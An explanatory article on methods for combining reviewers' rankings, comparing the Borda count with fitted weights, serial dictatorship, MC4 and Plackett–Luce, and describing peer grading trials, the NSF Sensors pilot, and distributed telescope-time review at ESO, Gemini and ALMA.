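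The order of the records also depends on the sample of graders. Under the true best rule for Mallows errors, (1,1,1,1,1,6) is second among the 462 records. Under the rule fitted to 100 graders, it is sixth, below every other record with five first places. The two rules are almost equally accurate overall, but a student with this record could reasonably ask why the grade depends on which 100 graders took part in a trial. Most instructors should stay with the Borda count, since a fitted rule gains less than one point over all pairs.

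### Fitted position weights

A compromise is to give each place a fixed number of points, chosen using data. A worse rank can't help a student as long as a better place never earns fewer points. The instructor can also publish the points before the exam.

Caragiannis and colleagues studied this approach with 392 visitors to a technology exhibition in Patras in 2016. Each visitor ranked six of 48 countries by population and six of 36 cities by cost of living. The correct orders were known, so the researchers could look for the points for each rank position that put the most pairs in the correct order. Finding the best points is computationally hard in general, but for lists of six they could search a grid of values.

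| Rule | Points for places 1 to 6 | Countries | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit for countries | 1, 0.50, 0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 81.83% | |
| Best fit for cities | 1, 0.90, 0.30, 0.30, 0.24, 0 | | 83.97% |
| Harmonic | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 | 80.94% | 82.54% |
| Borda | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 79.96% | 82.06% |

The fitted points put almost two percentage points more pairs in the correct order than the Borda count did, or 21 more of the 1,128 pairs of countries and 12 more of the 630 pairs of cities. This overstates the gain an organiser could expect, because the researchers fitted and scored the points on the same rankings and correct order. In simulations with invented errors, the best points varied widely from one run to the next, which suggests they partly reflect chance.

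The harmonic points are a fairer test, since they didn't depend on the data. They beat the Borda count by 11 pairs of countries and 3 pairs of cities, but did worse in all the simulations. Some items also appeared on more lists than others (each city was on 57 to 70), and the totals didn't correct for this.

The exam experiments give an upper limit on how much fitted points can improve on the Borda count in a large class. Every rule that gives points for places is a type-ordering rule, so it can't do better than the best rule of that kind. No choice of points could therefore gain more than 0.44 points over the Borda count on all pairs with the 2015 Patras errors, or more than 0.68 with the 2016 errors. Fitted weights are easier to defend than a fitted order of records, but they are unlikely to be much more accurate than the Borda count in peer grading.

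### Trials in real courses

The Patras simulations assume that graders make mistakes independently, but a trial at the University of Hamburg gives reason to doubt this. Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg (2015), in *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures*, describe a semester in which 219 students graded one another's homework while six teaching assistants marked the same work. Some wrong solutions received 0 from the assistants but moderate or high marks from the students, typically because many students had missed the same error. No way of combining rankings can correct a mistake that most graders share, and a noise matrix doesn't represent such mistakes, since it treats all papers with the same true place alike. The accuracy predicted from the Patras errors may therefore be too optimistic for subjects where a wrong solution can look right.

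On one sheet of two exercises, the Hamburg students each ranked five submissions instead of marking them. The Borda count did as well as several more complex statistical models on one exercise and better on the other. But all the methods agreed rather poorly with the assistants. Many students said they put less effort into ranking than into marking, because it was easier to come up with an order quickly. This weakens one of the main arguments for rankings, at least when students have little reason to take care.

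On the other exercises, the researchers converted the students' marks into rankings and compared the Borda count with averaging the marks. Averaging agreed better with the assistants, because most students graded only two submissions, which gave the Borda count only about six comparisons per submission. When students graded five, each submission had about 60 comparisons, and the Borda count and similar methods did substantially better.

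Raman and Joachims also derived their rankings from marks when they tested ranking methods on students' posters and reports. Such a test shows how well a method combines rankings, but not how carefully students would rank if nobody asked them for marks. Raman and Joachims thought direct rankings might be more accurate than derived ones, but the Hamburg students' comments suggest the opposite.

Few studies have tested ranking directly. In *Scaling Success*, Paul, Mantravadi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 122 studies of peer grading, of which 95 used marks and only 17 used rankings. They conclude that rankings are generally more reliable, citing among other evidence a study in which marks varied considerably but the order of the submissions stayed consistent. They also note that researchers have rarely compared the approaches directly. In one system they reviewed, students give marks first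 and then rank any submissions they marked equally. This keeps the information in the marks and may discourage the hasty ranking seen at Hamburg.

### Turning ranks into grades

Caragiannis suggests two ways to convert a final ranking into grades. A certificate can state the student's position, for example in the top 11% of 35,000 students, or the instructor can assign grades according to a distribution fixed in advance.

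Ties complicate both. With lists of six and correct graders, about 3.2% of the class gets each of the 31 possible scores, which is 1,129 students in a class of 35,000. The top 11% has room for 3,850 students. The 3,387 students with 28 points or more all fit, and the remaining 463 places are assigned by lottery among the students with 27 points, leaving out 666 others with that score. It is fairer to put the boundaries between scores, so that everyone with 27 points is in the top 13%.

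An organiser who needs finer distinctions can use the records to break ties. For example, (1,2,2,2,2,5) and (2,2,2,2,3,3) tie at 22 wins. With Mallows errors, if the two papers are at 20% and 40% from the top, the paper with the first place is better with probability about 64%. Using a fitted order only to break ties does no harm when graders are correct, because the theorem holds for any way of breaking ties. A paper also can't benefit from a worse rank, since that always lowers its score.

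When graders make mistakes, a paper's share of wins no longer shows directly how far it is from the top. With the 2015 Patras errors, even the best paper in a large class would win only 23 of its 30 comparisons on average, or 77%. With Mallows errors, only about 0.3% of papers would win all 30, compared with 3.2% if graders made no mistakes. The instructor should therefore take a student's percentile from the final ranking rather than from the share of wins.

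Neither percentiles nor a fixed distribution provides an absolute standard. If the instructor decides in advance to fail the bottom tenth, a tenth of the class fails even if everyone has mastered the material. Percentiles from different years are also comparable only if the classes were equally strong.

A ranking can still reduce the work of setting a pass mark. Staff could grade a few papers from different parts of the ranking to find roughly where passing work begins, and then read all the papers near that point themselves, because a misplaced paper there is most likely to change a result. They would still miss a paper that the students had placed far too high or too low, so the instructor would need to allow appeals. Caragiannis's list of open problems includes how best to combine a few expert grades with the students' rankings.

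## Rules that also use who was compared with whom

The Borda count and the fitted rules of the last section place each item using only the ranks it received. Suppose six items are numbered from best to worst, and six reviewers each correctly rank one of the lists {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5}, {5, 6} and {1, 6}. Item 1 has two wins, item 6 has none, and items 2 to 5 have one each. The Borda count orders those four at random and gets 12 of the 15 pairs right on average. But the reviewers' rankings determine the whole order, because 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and so on down to 6.

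Chains rarely work this well, because they reveal a complete order only if every item shares a list with the next one in the true order. If the organiser had placed the six items at random around the same ring of lists, the chance of this would have been 1 in 60. In a large exam, most neighbours in the true order share no list, and no chain can separate them either. Chains mainly help with pairs that are further apart.

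### Serial dictatorship

Caragiannis and colleagues tested a rule that relies entirely on chains. They call it random serial dictatorship, after a method of allocating houses in which people take turns, in random order, choosing from the houses that are left.

1. Take the reviewers' lists in random order.
2. From each list, copy every comparison that doesn't contradict the ones already copied, either directly or through a chain.
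3. Add every comparison that follows by chaining. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
4. If some pairs are still open, pick one at random, toss a coin, and add whatever follows from the result. Repeat until the order is complete.

When reviewers are correct, no list contradicts another, so the rule uses every comparison. In simulations with about 1,000 papers on random lists of 12, it recovered the order of 98.9% of the pairs, against 96.2% for the Borda count. With lists of two, it recovered only 62.7%, against 73.3% for Borda, and it first outperformed Borda at lists of five.

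With two papers per list, each paper is compared with only two others, and a chain ends as soon as it reaches a paper better than the one before. Longer lists provide many chains between the same two papers. Increasing the list length from 6 papers to 12 cut the rule's share of lost pairs from 5.4% to 1.1%, but only halved the Borda count's. Caragiannis and colleagues conjecture that the rule's losses shrink in proportion to 1/k², but they could not prove it. Their attempted proof linked every pair through a single intermediate paper, which requires longer lists as the pool grows.

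Chaining fails when the lists form separate groups, because no chain crosses from one group to another. When the same six graders ranked the same six papers, serial dictatorship recovered 65.2% of the pairs and the Borda count 81.6%. With separate copies of the 31-paper design, the figures were 72.7% and 92.1%. The Borda count does better because it uses the fact that the organiser filled the groups at random. A paper that beats every other paper in its group is probably better than one that loses to every other paper in a different group, even though no reviewer has linked the two.

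The rule's figures are low, but they are higher than the explanation given by Caragiannis and colleagues implies. They say that pairs from different groups have only an even chance of being ordered correctly. With groups of six, more than 99% of pairs are from different groups, so an even chance would put only about 50% of all pairs in the correct order. The completion step probably accounts for the difference. Once a coin toss puts the third paper of one group above the second paper of another, the first group's best paper also goes above the other group's worst.

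### MC4

*Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001) introduces several ways of combining rankings, partly for search engines that merge results from other search engines. Caragiannis and colleagues tried the strongest of them, MC4, on exam papers.

MC4 ranks items by a random walk. Each step picks another item at random and moves to it if more reviewers placed it above the current item than below. Otherwise, the walk stays where it is. After many steps, MC4 ranks the items by how much time the walk has spent at each. The walk tends to drift toward better items, so a win over an item it often visits counts for more than a win over one it seldom visits.

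If reviewers are correct, the walk eventually reaches an item that no other item has beaten and stays there. A common remedy is to make the walk jump to a random item now and then. With a jump in one step out of ten, the walk in the six-item example spends 45% of its time at item 1 and 15%, 14%, 12%, 9% and 4% at items 2 to 6, which puts the items in their true order. Items 4 and 5 each have one win, but item 4 ranks higher because it beat item 5, while item 5 beat item 6, which the walk visits less often.

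### What happens when reviewers make mistakes

The next table shows the percentage of pairs recovered when the simulated graders made mistakes, with 1,000 papers and lists of eight. Each grader had a fixed chance of getting a comparison right, drawn at random from the range in the first column.

| Chance of a correct comparison | Borda | Serial dictatorship | MC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94.2 | 97.2 | 96.4 |
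| 90–100% | 93.9 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| 80–100% | 93.5 | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| 70–100% | 92.6 | 85.4 | 88.3 |
| 60–100% | 91.1 | 80.1 | 86.5 |
| 50–100% | 88.3 | 74.0 | 84.3 |

The Borda count is already ahead in the second row, where graders get fewer than 5% of comparisons wrong on average. The students at Patras got 27% of their comparisons wrong in 2015 and 17% in 2016, so a peer-graded course is well inside the range where Borda does better.

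A single reversed comparison has very little effect on the Borda count, since it moves one point from the better paper to the worse one. Under serial dictatorship, the same mistake can affect many other pairs. Suppose the rule has already placed 50 papers above a weak paper W and 50 papers below a strong paper S. If it then copies a mistaken comparison that puts W above S, chaining places W and the 50 papers above it ahead of S and the 50 papers below it. That one mistake decides up to 51 × 51 = 2,601 pairs, and the rule rejects any later list that contradicts them, however many graders agree with that list.

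MC4 does count votes, but in a pool of 1,000 papers, most of the pairs that get compared are compared by only one grader. That grader's preference is then the majority, so one mistake can send the walk from an excellent paper to a poor one.

Serial dictatorship also depends on the order in which it processes the lists. In the six-item example, suppose the reviewer of {1, 6} wrongly puts item 6 first. The six answers now form a cycle, and the rule drops whichever list comes last. Processing {1, 6} last gives the true order, but processing {3, 4} last gives 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3, which has 9 of the 15 pairs wrong. In 500 simulated exams at the highest error level, the rule's accuracy varied widely between exams, while the Borda count's varied about as little as it did with correct graders.

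A second simulation study found a similar reversal with a different rule. *Simulation Study on a New Peer Review Approach* (Steppi, Qu and colleagues, 2018) modelled grant applicants who review one another's proposals, typically with 40 applicants reviewing seven proposals each. It compared the Borda count with a relative of the Kemeny rule, which looks for the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. The Kemeny relative did better when reviewers were accurate, but the Borda count held up better as their errors grew. Spreading the comparisons evenly over all pairs of proposals helped both methods.

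With short lists, many different orders fit the comparisons almost equally well, which may be why the best-fitting order can be a poor choice. Steppi and colleagues therefore collected a set of near-optimal orders and combined them with a Borda count. In pools small enough to find the exact best-fitting order, the combined order tended to be more accurate.

Knowing which papers were compared with each other can still be useful when graders make mistakes, but a rule has to treat each comparison as uncertain evidence. Giving more weight to good graders is not enough. Caragiannis and colleagues also tried rules that did this, judging graders by how well their own papers did, and found no significant improvement.

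### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The reviewer picks the best item on the list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each item has a positive number called its worth, written α. At each step, an item's chance of being picked is its worth divided by the total worth of the items still available. If A, B and C have worths 4, 2 and 1, A comes first with probability 4/7 and B then beats C with probability 2/3. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 8/21, or about 38%.

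For a list ranked i₁, i₂, …, iₖ, the probability is the product, over all positions j, of

α(iⱼ) / ( α(iⱼ) + α(iⱼ₊₁) + … + α(iₖ) ).

The formula includes only the items on the reviewer's own list, so the model applies directly to partial rankings. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the worths that make the full set of submitted rankings most probable, and the final ranking orders the items by worth.

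With two items per list, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which corrects for the strength of the items each item is compared with. The fitted worths make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Suppose A beats B in 9 of 12 comparisons, B beats C in 3 of 4, and C beats D in 9 of 12.

| Item | Wins | Comparisons | Share of wins | Fitted worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 12 | 75% | 27 |
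| B | 6 | 16 | 37.5% | 9 |
| C | 10 | 16 | 62.5% | 3 |
| D | 3 | 12 | 25% | 1 |

C has more wins than B and a higher share of wins, because it was mostly compared with the weak item D, while B was mostly compared with the strong item A. The model corrects for this, which the Borda count cannot do, and ranks B above C because B won three of their four direct comparisons. It also estimates that A would beat D 27 times out of 28, although the two were never compared.

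The fitting can fail when lists are short. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*, explain that every worth has a finite, nonzero estimate only if a path of wins and a path of losses connect every pair of items. An item that always wins gets an infinite worth, and one that always loses gets zero. The ordinary fit failed for the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American motor-racing series, because four drivers finished last in every race they entered. It also fails when every reviewer ranks correctly, because no chain of wins then leads from a worse item to a better one.

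Turner and colleagues' software avoids this by adding an imaginary item of fixed worth. By default, every real item gets half a win and half a loss against it. This keeps all the estimates finite and pulls them slightly toward one another, which usually makes them more accurate. The software is also fast, fitting 5,000 rankings of ten items in 1.4 seconds.

If the lists form two separate groups, the rankings contain no information about which group is stronger, and the imaginary item doesn't provide any. The program stops with an error message without that item. Adding it produces a complete ranking, but the comparison between groups depends on assuming that they are about equally strong. The Borda count makes the same assumption, which is wrong if the groups are research fields of different quality.

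### When the companions are not a fair sample

Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, tested what happens when strong items are mostly compared with other strong items. They split the items into a better and a worse half, and made 80% of the lists using items from only one of the halves. Each reviewer ranked three to five items. They compared the Borda count and Plackett–Luce with their own method, MASTER, which searches for an order that agrees with as many comparisons as possible. The table gives the percentage of pairs in the wrong order, for pools of 100 to 500 items.

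| How reviewers made mistakes | Borda | Plackett–Luce | MASTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the Plackett–Luce model assumes | 34–36 | 1–2 | 3–6 |
| Ten times more noise in judging the better half | 34–37 | 19–20 | 5–9 |
| Items in the bottom quarter sometimes got a large boost | 32–34 | 4–5 | under 0.2 |

More reviews would not have fixed the Borda count's errors. With 100 items there were 10,000 reviewers, so each item appeared on about 400 lists. With that many lists, chance has little effect, and nearly all of the errors are systematic.

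The harm would probably be smaller in a well-run review than these figures suggest. Even if no list included items from both halves, the Borda count would misorder only about 25% of all pairs, provided it ordered each half perfectly. The extra errors probably arose because some items appeared on up to three times as many lists as others. An organiser can avoid that source of error by giving every item the same number of reviews.

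Plackett–Luce assumes that the odds between two items are the same whatever else is on the list, and that judgments of all items are equally noisy. If reviewers find ambitious proposals harder to judge than routine ones, the fitted order can be badly wrong too. The second row of the table shows such a case, though Plackett–Luce still does better there than the Borda count.

Zhang and Chen also ranked 875 tennis players using men's professional matches from 2000 to 2018. Only 7% of the pairs had met, and successful players mostly met other successful players. A simple count of wins put David Ferrer fourth, ahead of Andy Murray. Bradley–Terry and MASTER both put Novak Djokovic, Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Murray in the top four, but they ordered roughly a quarter of all pairs of players differently. An organiser who gives up the Borda count because it ignores who was compared with whom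 therefore still has to choose among methods that can produce very different rankings.

*From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) also compared several ways of combining judgments, using a language model's judgments of pairs of research papers. Plain Bradley–Terry with maximum likelihood gave the best overall results, ahead of more elaborate statistical models and methods such as PageRank, which uses a random walk as MC4 does. This supports Bradley–Terry over random walks but isn't evidence about the Borda count.

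### Comparing rules by splitting the reviewers

Simulations require a true order and a model of mistakes, which a real review doesn't have. The method of Berker and colleagues, introduced in section two, needs only the submitted rankings. It works as follows for short lists.

1. Assign each reviewer to one of two halves by a coin toss.
2. Apply each rule to the two halves separately, which gives two complete rankings per rule.
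3. Measure how much the two rankings disagree, counting a tie as half a disagreement.
4. Repeat with new splits, and choose the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

With short lists, some items have most of their reviews in one half, so the researchers give those items less weight. A proposal with ten reviews gets full weight if five are in each half, about 50% of that weight if the split is four and six, and none if all ten are in one half.

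They first checked the method on simulated reviews with a known true order, in which each of 100 reviewers ranked ten of 100 items. One set of reviews followed the Mallows model and the other followed Plackett–Luce. In both sets, rules with less disagreement between halves also tended to come closer to the true order. The rule matched to the model (the Kemeny rule for Mallows, maximum likelihood for Plackett–Luce) did best on both measures.

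The simulated reviewers were very accurate, at least in the Plackett–Luce set. With the worths the researchers chose, an item beats one ranked ten places below it more than 99% of the time, and only about 2% of comparisons on a random list are wrong. The advantage of a matched rule could be quite different with reviewers like the students at Patras.

Berker and colleagues then applied the method to two rounds of proposals at ALMA, one with 1,635 proposals and the other with 1,729, with ten per reviewer. The Borda count, Plackett–Luce and a set of fitted position weights had about the same disagreement between halves. Rules that use less of each ranking, such as counting only first places, did worse. The comparison favored the fitted weights, because the researchers chose them to minimize disagreement on the same splits used for the test. Since even these weights barely reduced disagreement,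 the Borda count's equal steps must be close to the most consistent choice for ALMA.

The Kemeny rule did notably worse. Computing its exact result for more than 1,600 proposals is impractical, so the researchers stopped the search after 15 minutes per split and used the best order found by then. The poor result may therefore be due to the rule, the incomplete search, or both. An incomplete search can still be enough in principle, since Zhang and Chen proved that their similar method needs only an order that fits the comparisons at least as well as the true order does.

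Trimmed Borda, which drops each item's best and worst rank before counting, increased disagreement compared with the ordinary Borda count, and did so more on the ALMA data than in the simulations. This is evidence against trimming, but the test makes trimming look worse than it would be in practice. Each half of the data contains about five ranks per proposal, so dropping two discards 40% of them, compared with 20% when all ten are used. The researchers did not test ALMA's own rule, which drops only the worst rank.

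An observatory cares more about which proposals get telescope time than about the full ranking. When the researchers compared only the top 240 proposals from each half, roughly as many as ALMA had accepted in the first of the two rounds, the order of the rules from best to worst was similar.

### What agreement between halves can show

If a rule has no systematic error, its results vary around the truth only by chance, and the expected squared difference between two independent results is twice the variance. Among such rules, the one whose two results differ least on average is therefore also the most accurate. The method relies on this reasoning, which fails if a rule makes the same mistake in both halves.

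The clearest case is a rule that ignores the reviews and always returns alphabetical order, so both halves of the reviews give the same ranking. Berker and colleagues exclude this rule by requiring every rule to treat all items alike. The Borda count meets that requirement but can still be biased by which other items an item is compared with. If topics differ in strength and each list covers only one topic, then with enough reviewers both halves will produce nearly the same Borda ranking, with the same mistakes.

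ALMA matches proposals to reviewers' expertise, so a proposal is probably compared with similar proposals in each half. If some topics were stronger than others, the Borda count could misplace their proposals the same way in both halves and still do well on the test. Equal agreement between halves shows that Plackett–Luce would not make ALMA's results noticeably more repeatable, but it might still make them more accurate.

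Disagreement is easier to interpret because, if there is a true order and two halves disagree about a pair, one of them must be wrong. Their average error is therefore at least half their disagreement. Berker and colleagues also tested reviewers' scores from another telescope trial, in which 119 proposals each had six to eight scores. Averaging the scores gave the lowest disagreement of the six methods they tried, but the two halves still disagreed about 36% of the pairs. A half-panel of three or four reviewers thus got at least 18% of the pairs wrong on average. A full panel should do better, but this test doesn't measure how much better.

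### When simplicity is worth the loss

The case for the Borda count is strongest when lists are random and reviewers make a fair number of mistakes. Under those conditions, the rules that beat it with perfect reviewers do worse than it does, and differences in the strength of the other items on each list mostly average out over an item's lists. At ALMA's size, a fitted model did not visibly improve consistency, so an organiser would need another reason to use one.

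A simple rule is useful when applicants can challenge the result, because they can check a Borda score by adding up a few ranks. If the organiser discovers that a reviewer submitted a list upside down, correcting it changes only the scores of the items on that list. Under Plackett–Luce, the same correction can change the worth of every item connected to that list, including proposals the reviewer never saw.

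The loss is too large when proposals of similar quality are listed together, whether deliberately or by accident. Steppi and colleagues suggest a two-stage review in which the second stage groups proposals that finished close together in the first, so that reviewers compare them directly. A Borda count of the second stage would be almost useless, because nearly every proposal would win about half of its comparisons. The problem is milder when proposals are grouped by topic and some topics are stronger than others. Plackett–Luce can correct for both kinds of grouping if enough lists connect the groups.

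Organisers who are unsure can compute both rankings and look at the proposals that fall on different sides of the funding line. If those the model moves above the line come mainly from one topic, they were probably compared with stronger proposals than average, so the Borda count ranked them unfairly low. If they are spread across topics, the two rules probably differ only in how they order nearly equal proposals, and the Borda count is easier to defend because it is simpler.

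## Borda counts in grant and telescope-time review

When Merrifield received his 113 applications, demand for the European Southern Observatory's telescopes had doubled within a decade, from about 500 applications per half-year to more than 1,000. Merrifield and Saari feared that the overload would make committee members judge less reliably, and that applicants would then see the result as partly luck and submit even more applications.

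### Merrifield and Saari's plan

Their alternative works like this:

1. Each applicant names a sub-field and receives m other applications from it. If the applicant declares a conflict of interest, the observatory sends a replacement.
2. The applicant ranks the m applications in the order the community would probably choose. Anyone who misses the deadline drops out of the competition.
3. The observatory combines the lists with a Borda count.
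4. Applicants whose lists agree well with the result move up a few places.
5. A small committee merges the rankings of the sub-fields. It starts at the top and stops when the telescope time runs out, so its work doesn't grow with the number of applications.

Someone who submits three applications has to rank three lists, which makes extra lottery tickets more expensive.

Merrifield and Saari tested the plan on a simulated round of 100 applications with a known true order. The simulated assessors couldn't distinguish applications within ten places of each other, but ranked all others correctly. Even with two applications per assessor, the Borda count identified the best ones reasonably well, although only three scores were possible and about a third of the applications shared the top one. With eight per assessor, the typical error in the final ranking was about ten places, roughly the limit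 of what the assessors could distinguish. Errors were smaller near the top and bottom, which helps when a telescope has time for only one application in five or ten.

In a second simulation, 85% of the assessors were competent, 10% ranked at random and 5% maliciously reversed their lists. If a competent assessor gives the better of two applications an average lead of d points, a random assessor gives it no lead and a malicious one gives it −d, so the average lead is 0.85d − 0.05d = 0.80d. The better application still leads on average, but by a fifth less, so chance can more easily reverse the order. With eight assessors per application, about one application in three has at least one malicious assessor, and an excellent application can lose 7 of its 56 points to each one.

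Merrifield and Saari then removed the assessors whose lists disagreed most with the combined ranking and repeated the count, which brought the result closer to the true order. This works in the simulation because the competent majority share one view of the applications. If the majority were wrong about an unusual idea, the same step would remove the assessors who understood it.

They saw a related danger in asking applicants to predict the consensus, since this could drive the process toward "conservative mediocrity". An assessor who likes a speculative proposal has a reason to rank it low if others probably will. They proposed telling all assessors to favor exciting speculative work, so that a good prediction of the consensus would rank it high. A ranked list also can't convey a fatal objection, such as that somebody made the same observations decades ago. They suggested that experts check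 the few successful applications for such objections at the end.

### The National Science Foundation's pilot

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried the plan in its Sensors and Sensing Systems programme, for proposals due on October 1, 2013. It set out the rules in advance in *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals*.

The programme director sorted the proposals into groups of 25 to 40 on related subjects. Each applicant had 30 days to review seven proposals from the same group, or fourteen if they had submitted two. If an applicant missed the deadline, NSF disqualified their own proposal and returned it without reviews. NSF wanted each applicant to review enough proposals to produce a meaningful ranking and deter frivolous extra submissions, but not so many that it would put off people with several good proposals.

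For every proposal, the reviewer wrote comments, gave a rating from Poor to Excellent, and ranked it against the others. Only the ranks entered the Borda count. First place earned 6 points and last place 0, so seven reviewers could give a proposal at most 42 points, and NSF divided the total by 42. A proposal ranked 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 has 30 points and a score of 0.71.

NSF discouraged ties but had a rule for them. If a reviewer couldn't decide which of two proposals should be second and which third, each received 4.5 points, the average of 5 and 4. Each proposal got half a point for its comparison with the other, and the points on every list still added up to 21.

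The programme director added a small bonus for applicants whose rankings agreed with their group's, then merged the groups and decided what to recommend for funding. The Borda ranking was only advice, and it covered each group separately, so it provided no evidence about whether the tenth proposal in one group was better than the tenth in another.

Small groups made direct comparisons common. In a group of 33 proposals with random lists of seven, about 80% of pairs appear together on at least one list. At ALMA, fewer than 6% of pairs do, because each proposal can appear on lists with at most 90 of the roughly 1,600 others.

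NSF (2016) reported that applicants submitted 131 projects, more than in any of the previous 14 rounds, and that it divided them into four groups. Compulsory reviewing didn't scare people away, although anyone who disliked it could wait for the ordinary round in February. The pilot also aimed to reduce multiple and repeated submissions, but the large turnout is no evidence that it did.

Seven reviews per proposal was about twice the usual three or four in this programme. The reviews were also longer, averaging 375 words instead of 265. The programme officer who ran the pilot was pleased with them. Other programme directors read 35 reviews of five proposals and considered them comparable with or somewhat worse than the reviews they normally received.

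NSF saved the cost of bringing panel members together. Administrative staff spent about as much time per proposal as before. The programme officer's workload fell substantially, despite extra work at the start to identify conflicts of interest. However, the applicants wrote roughly 900 reviews, so much of the work moved to people whose time wasn't in NSF's budget.

The average rating hardly changed, at 3.1 on a five-point scale compared with 3.2 in earlier years. Reviewers of the same proposal disagreed more, with a standard deviation of 0.74 instead of 0.44. Part of this difference arises because standard deviations calculated from three or four ratings tend to be too low, but correcting for this would raise the older figure to only 0.5 or 0.6. NSF suggested that the earlier ratings may have been closer together because panel members had discussed the proposals.

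We can also use these figures to roughly estimate how reliable seven reviews are. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.74, chance alone gives averages of seven a standard deviation of 0.74/√7, or 0.28. The proposals' actual averages had a standard deviation of about 0.4. Since 0.28² is about half of 0.4², roughly half of the variance between proposals was probably noise. The same people produced the rankings, so the Borda scores were unlikely to be much more reliable.

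*A radical change in peer review*, a summary of Science magazine's coverage, reported that NSF officials were considering whether to extend the pilot to other programmes. NSF's 2016 report announced no second round and gave no reason. One possible reason is that NSF had made its panels cheaper. According to *Proposal Management Efficiencies*, a section of NSF's 2016 budget request, online meetings and cheaper tickets had cut the cost of panel pay and travel from over $36 million in 2011 to less than $24 million in 2013. NSF planned to hold at least 40% of panels online, and the plan didn't include reviews by applicants.

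NSF also reduced submissions more effectively by abolishing deadlines. When an earth-science programme did this, its proposals fell from between 176 and 198 a year to between 66 and 87. NSF extended the pilot to four more programmes.

### When a panel ranks its own shortlist

A conventional panel can also use a Borda count after its members have discussed the same shortlist. Every member then ranks every proposal, so no proposal gains or loses by being compared with an unusually weak or strong group. The count is needed only to reach a compromise between members who still disagree. Unlike averaging scores, it gives every member the same number of points to distribute, so members can't gain extra influence by giving extreme scores.

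Conflicts of interest make this harder. Under the rule Harrus recommended, a member with a conflict ranks only the other proposals. Suppose five members rank a shortlist of five. Three of them put A first and B second, and a fourth puts B first and A second. The fifth member works at the same university as A's applicant, so she ranks only the other four proposals and puts B first. A has 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 15 points, and B has 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 16. B leads, although three of the four members who compared the two prefer A.

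Dividing by the number of comparisons corrects this. A won 15 of its 16 comparisons, or 94%, and B won 16 of 19, or 84%. B still gets a slight advantage, since it came first on the fifth list without having to beat A. The panel could avoid that by ignoring the fifth list, which leaves A ahead by 15 points to 13. But if most members have a conflict with one proposal each, ignoring their lists would leave hardly any.

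### The telescopes

In ESO's trial of distributed review, 167 applicants each assessed eight proposals that the regular committee was also reviewing. Singh Chawla (2020), in *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots*, reported that the applicants agreed with one another about as often as committee members did. Each applicant received four proposals close to their expertise, two far from it and two in between, as judged by an algorithm that compared the proposals with the applicant's publications. Singh Chawla also wrote that NSF had not released the results of its pilot, but NSF's 2016 report contains the figures above.

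ESO's regular committee combines grades, not Borda points. In their paper on the trial, *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020), the astronomer Wolfgang Kerzendorf and colleagues explain that three referees first grade each proposal from 1 to 5. The final order follows the grades the panel gives at its meeting. The agreement found in the trial is therefore evidence about applicants as reviewers, not about the Borda count.

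By 2024, ESO was sending about half of its roughly 1,800 proposals a year to distributed review, according to Physics Today's *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (2024). Nando Patat, who runs the office responsible, said this gives the panels more time to discuss the other half. Some applicants at ESO and elsewhere are unhappy with distributed review. The astronomer Meredith MacGregor told the magazine that most people find it frustrating and that it "seems chaotic".

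Gemini, another observatory, allocates about a tenth of its time through distributed review. It first held a trial with Canadian applicants, who were few enough that each could review all the others' proposals. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports "some correlation" between the trial's results and the regular committee's grades.

Among large observatories, ALMA uses the method closest to a Borda count. It combines the ten ranks each proposal receives, and a plain average of them would give the Borda order. Since 2023 it has adjusted the ranking by scientific category, so that the best tenth of the proposals on galaxies, for example, counts as equal to the best tenth of those on planets. This prevents a category from suffering because of how its reviewers happened to rank, but it assumes that all categories are equally strong. Reviewers mostly rank proposals close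 to their own field, so their rankings provide little evidence to test this assumption.

In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) compared eight rounds of panel review with five rounds of distributed review, covering more than 20,000 proposals. Panel members scored about 100 proposals each, while distributed reviewers ranked ten. To make the two comparable, they used the panels' scores to simulate reviewers who rank lists of ten.

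The ten ranks of a typical proposal had a root-mean-square spread of 2.63 places in the distributed rounds and 2.59 in the lists simulated from the panels' scores before discussion. Purely random ranks would have a spread of 2.87. The disagreement already existed among the more senior scientists on the panels, so distributed review didn't cause it.

Discussion reduced the spread to 2.40 places. In the simulated lists, 17% of proposals still received both the best and the worst possible rank after discussion, compared with about 26% in distributed review. Carpenter and Corvillón also measured how often two reviewers who had assessed the same pair of proposals put them in the same order. Distributed reviewers and panel members before discussion both did so 56% to 57% of the time. After discussion, panel members agreed on 63% to 71% of pairs.

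The higher agreement doesn't prove that the panels' decisions were better. A discussion can correct a misunderstanding, but it can also lead quieter members to follow a confident one. ALMA's distributed reviewers changed only 6.5% of their ranks after getting the chance to read one another's comments.

The agreement before discussion limits how accurate the reviewers can be. Suppose there is a true order and each reviewer independently gets a pair right with probability p. Two reviewers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². If this equals 0.565, p is about 0.68. If some pairs are harder than others, the average accuracy is lower. The students at Patras were more accurate, at 73% and 83%, but their papers had an indisputable order.

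Merrifield and Saari's simulation was very optimistic by the same measure. Its competent assessors got about 90% of pairs right, and even with the random and malicious assessors included, two assessors would have agreed on about 76% of pairs. Eight applications per assessor may be enough at that level of agreement, but real reviewers produce a far less certain ranking even from lists of ten.

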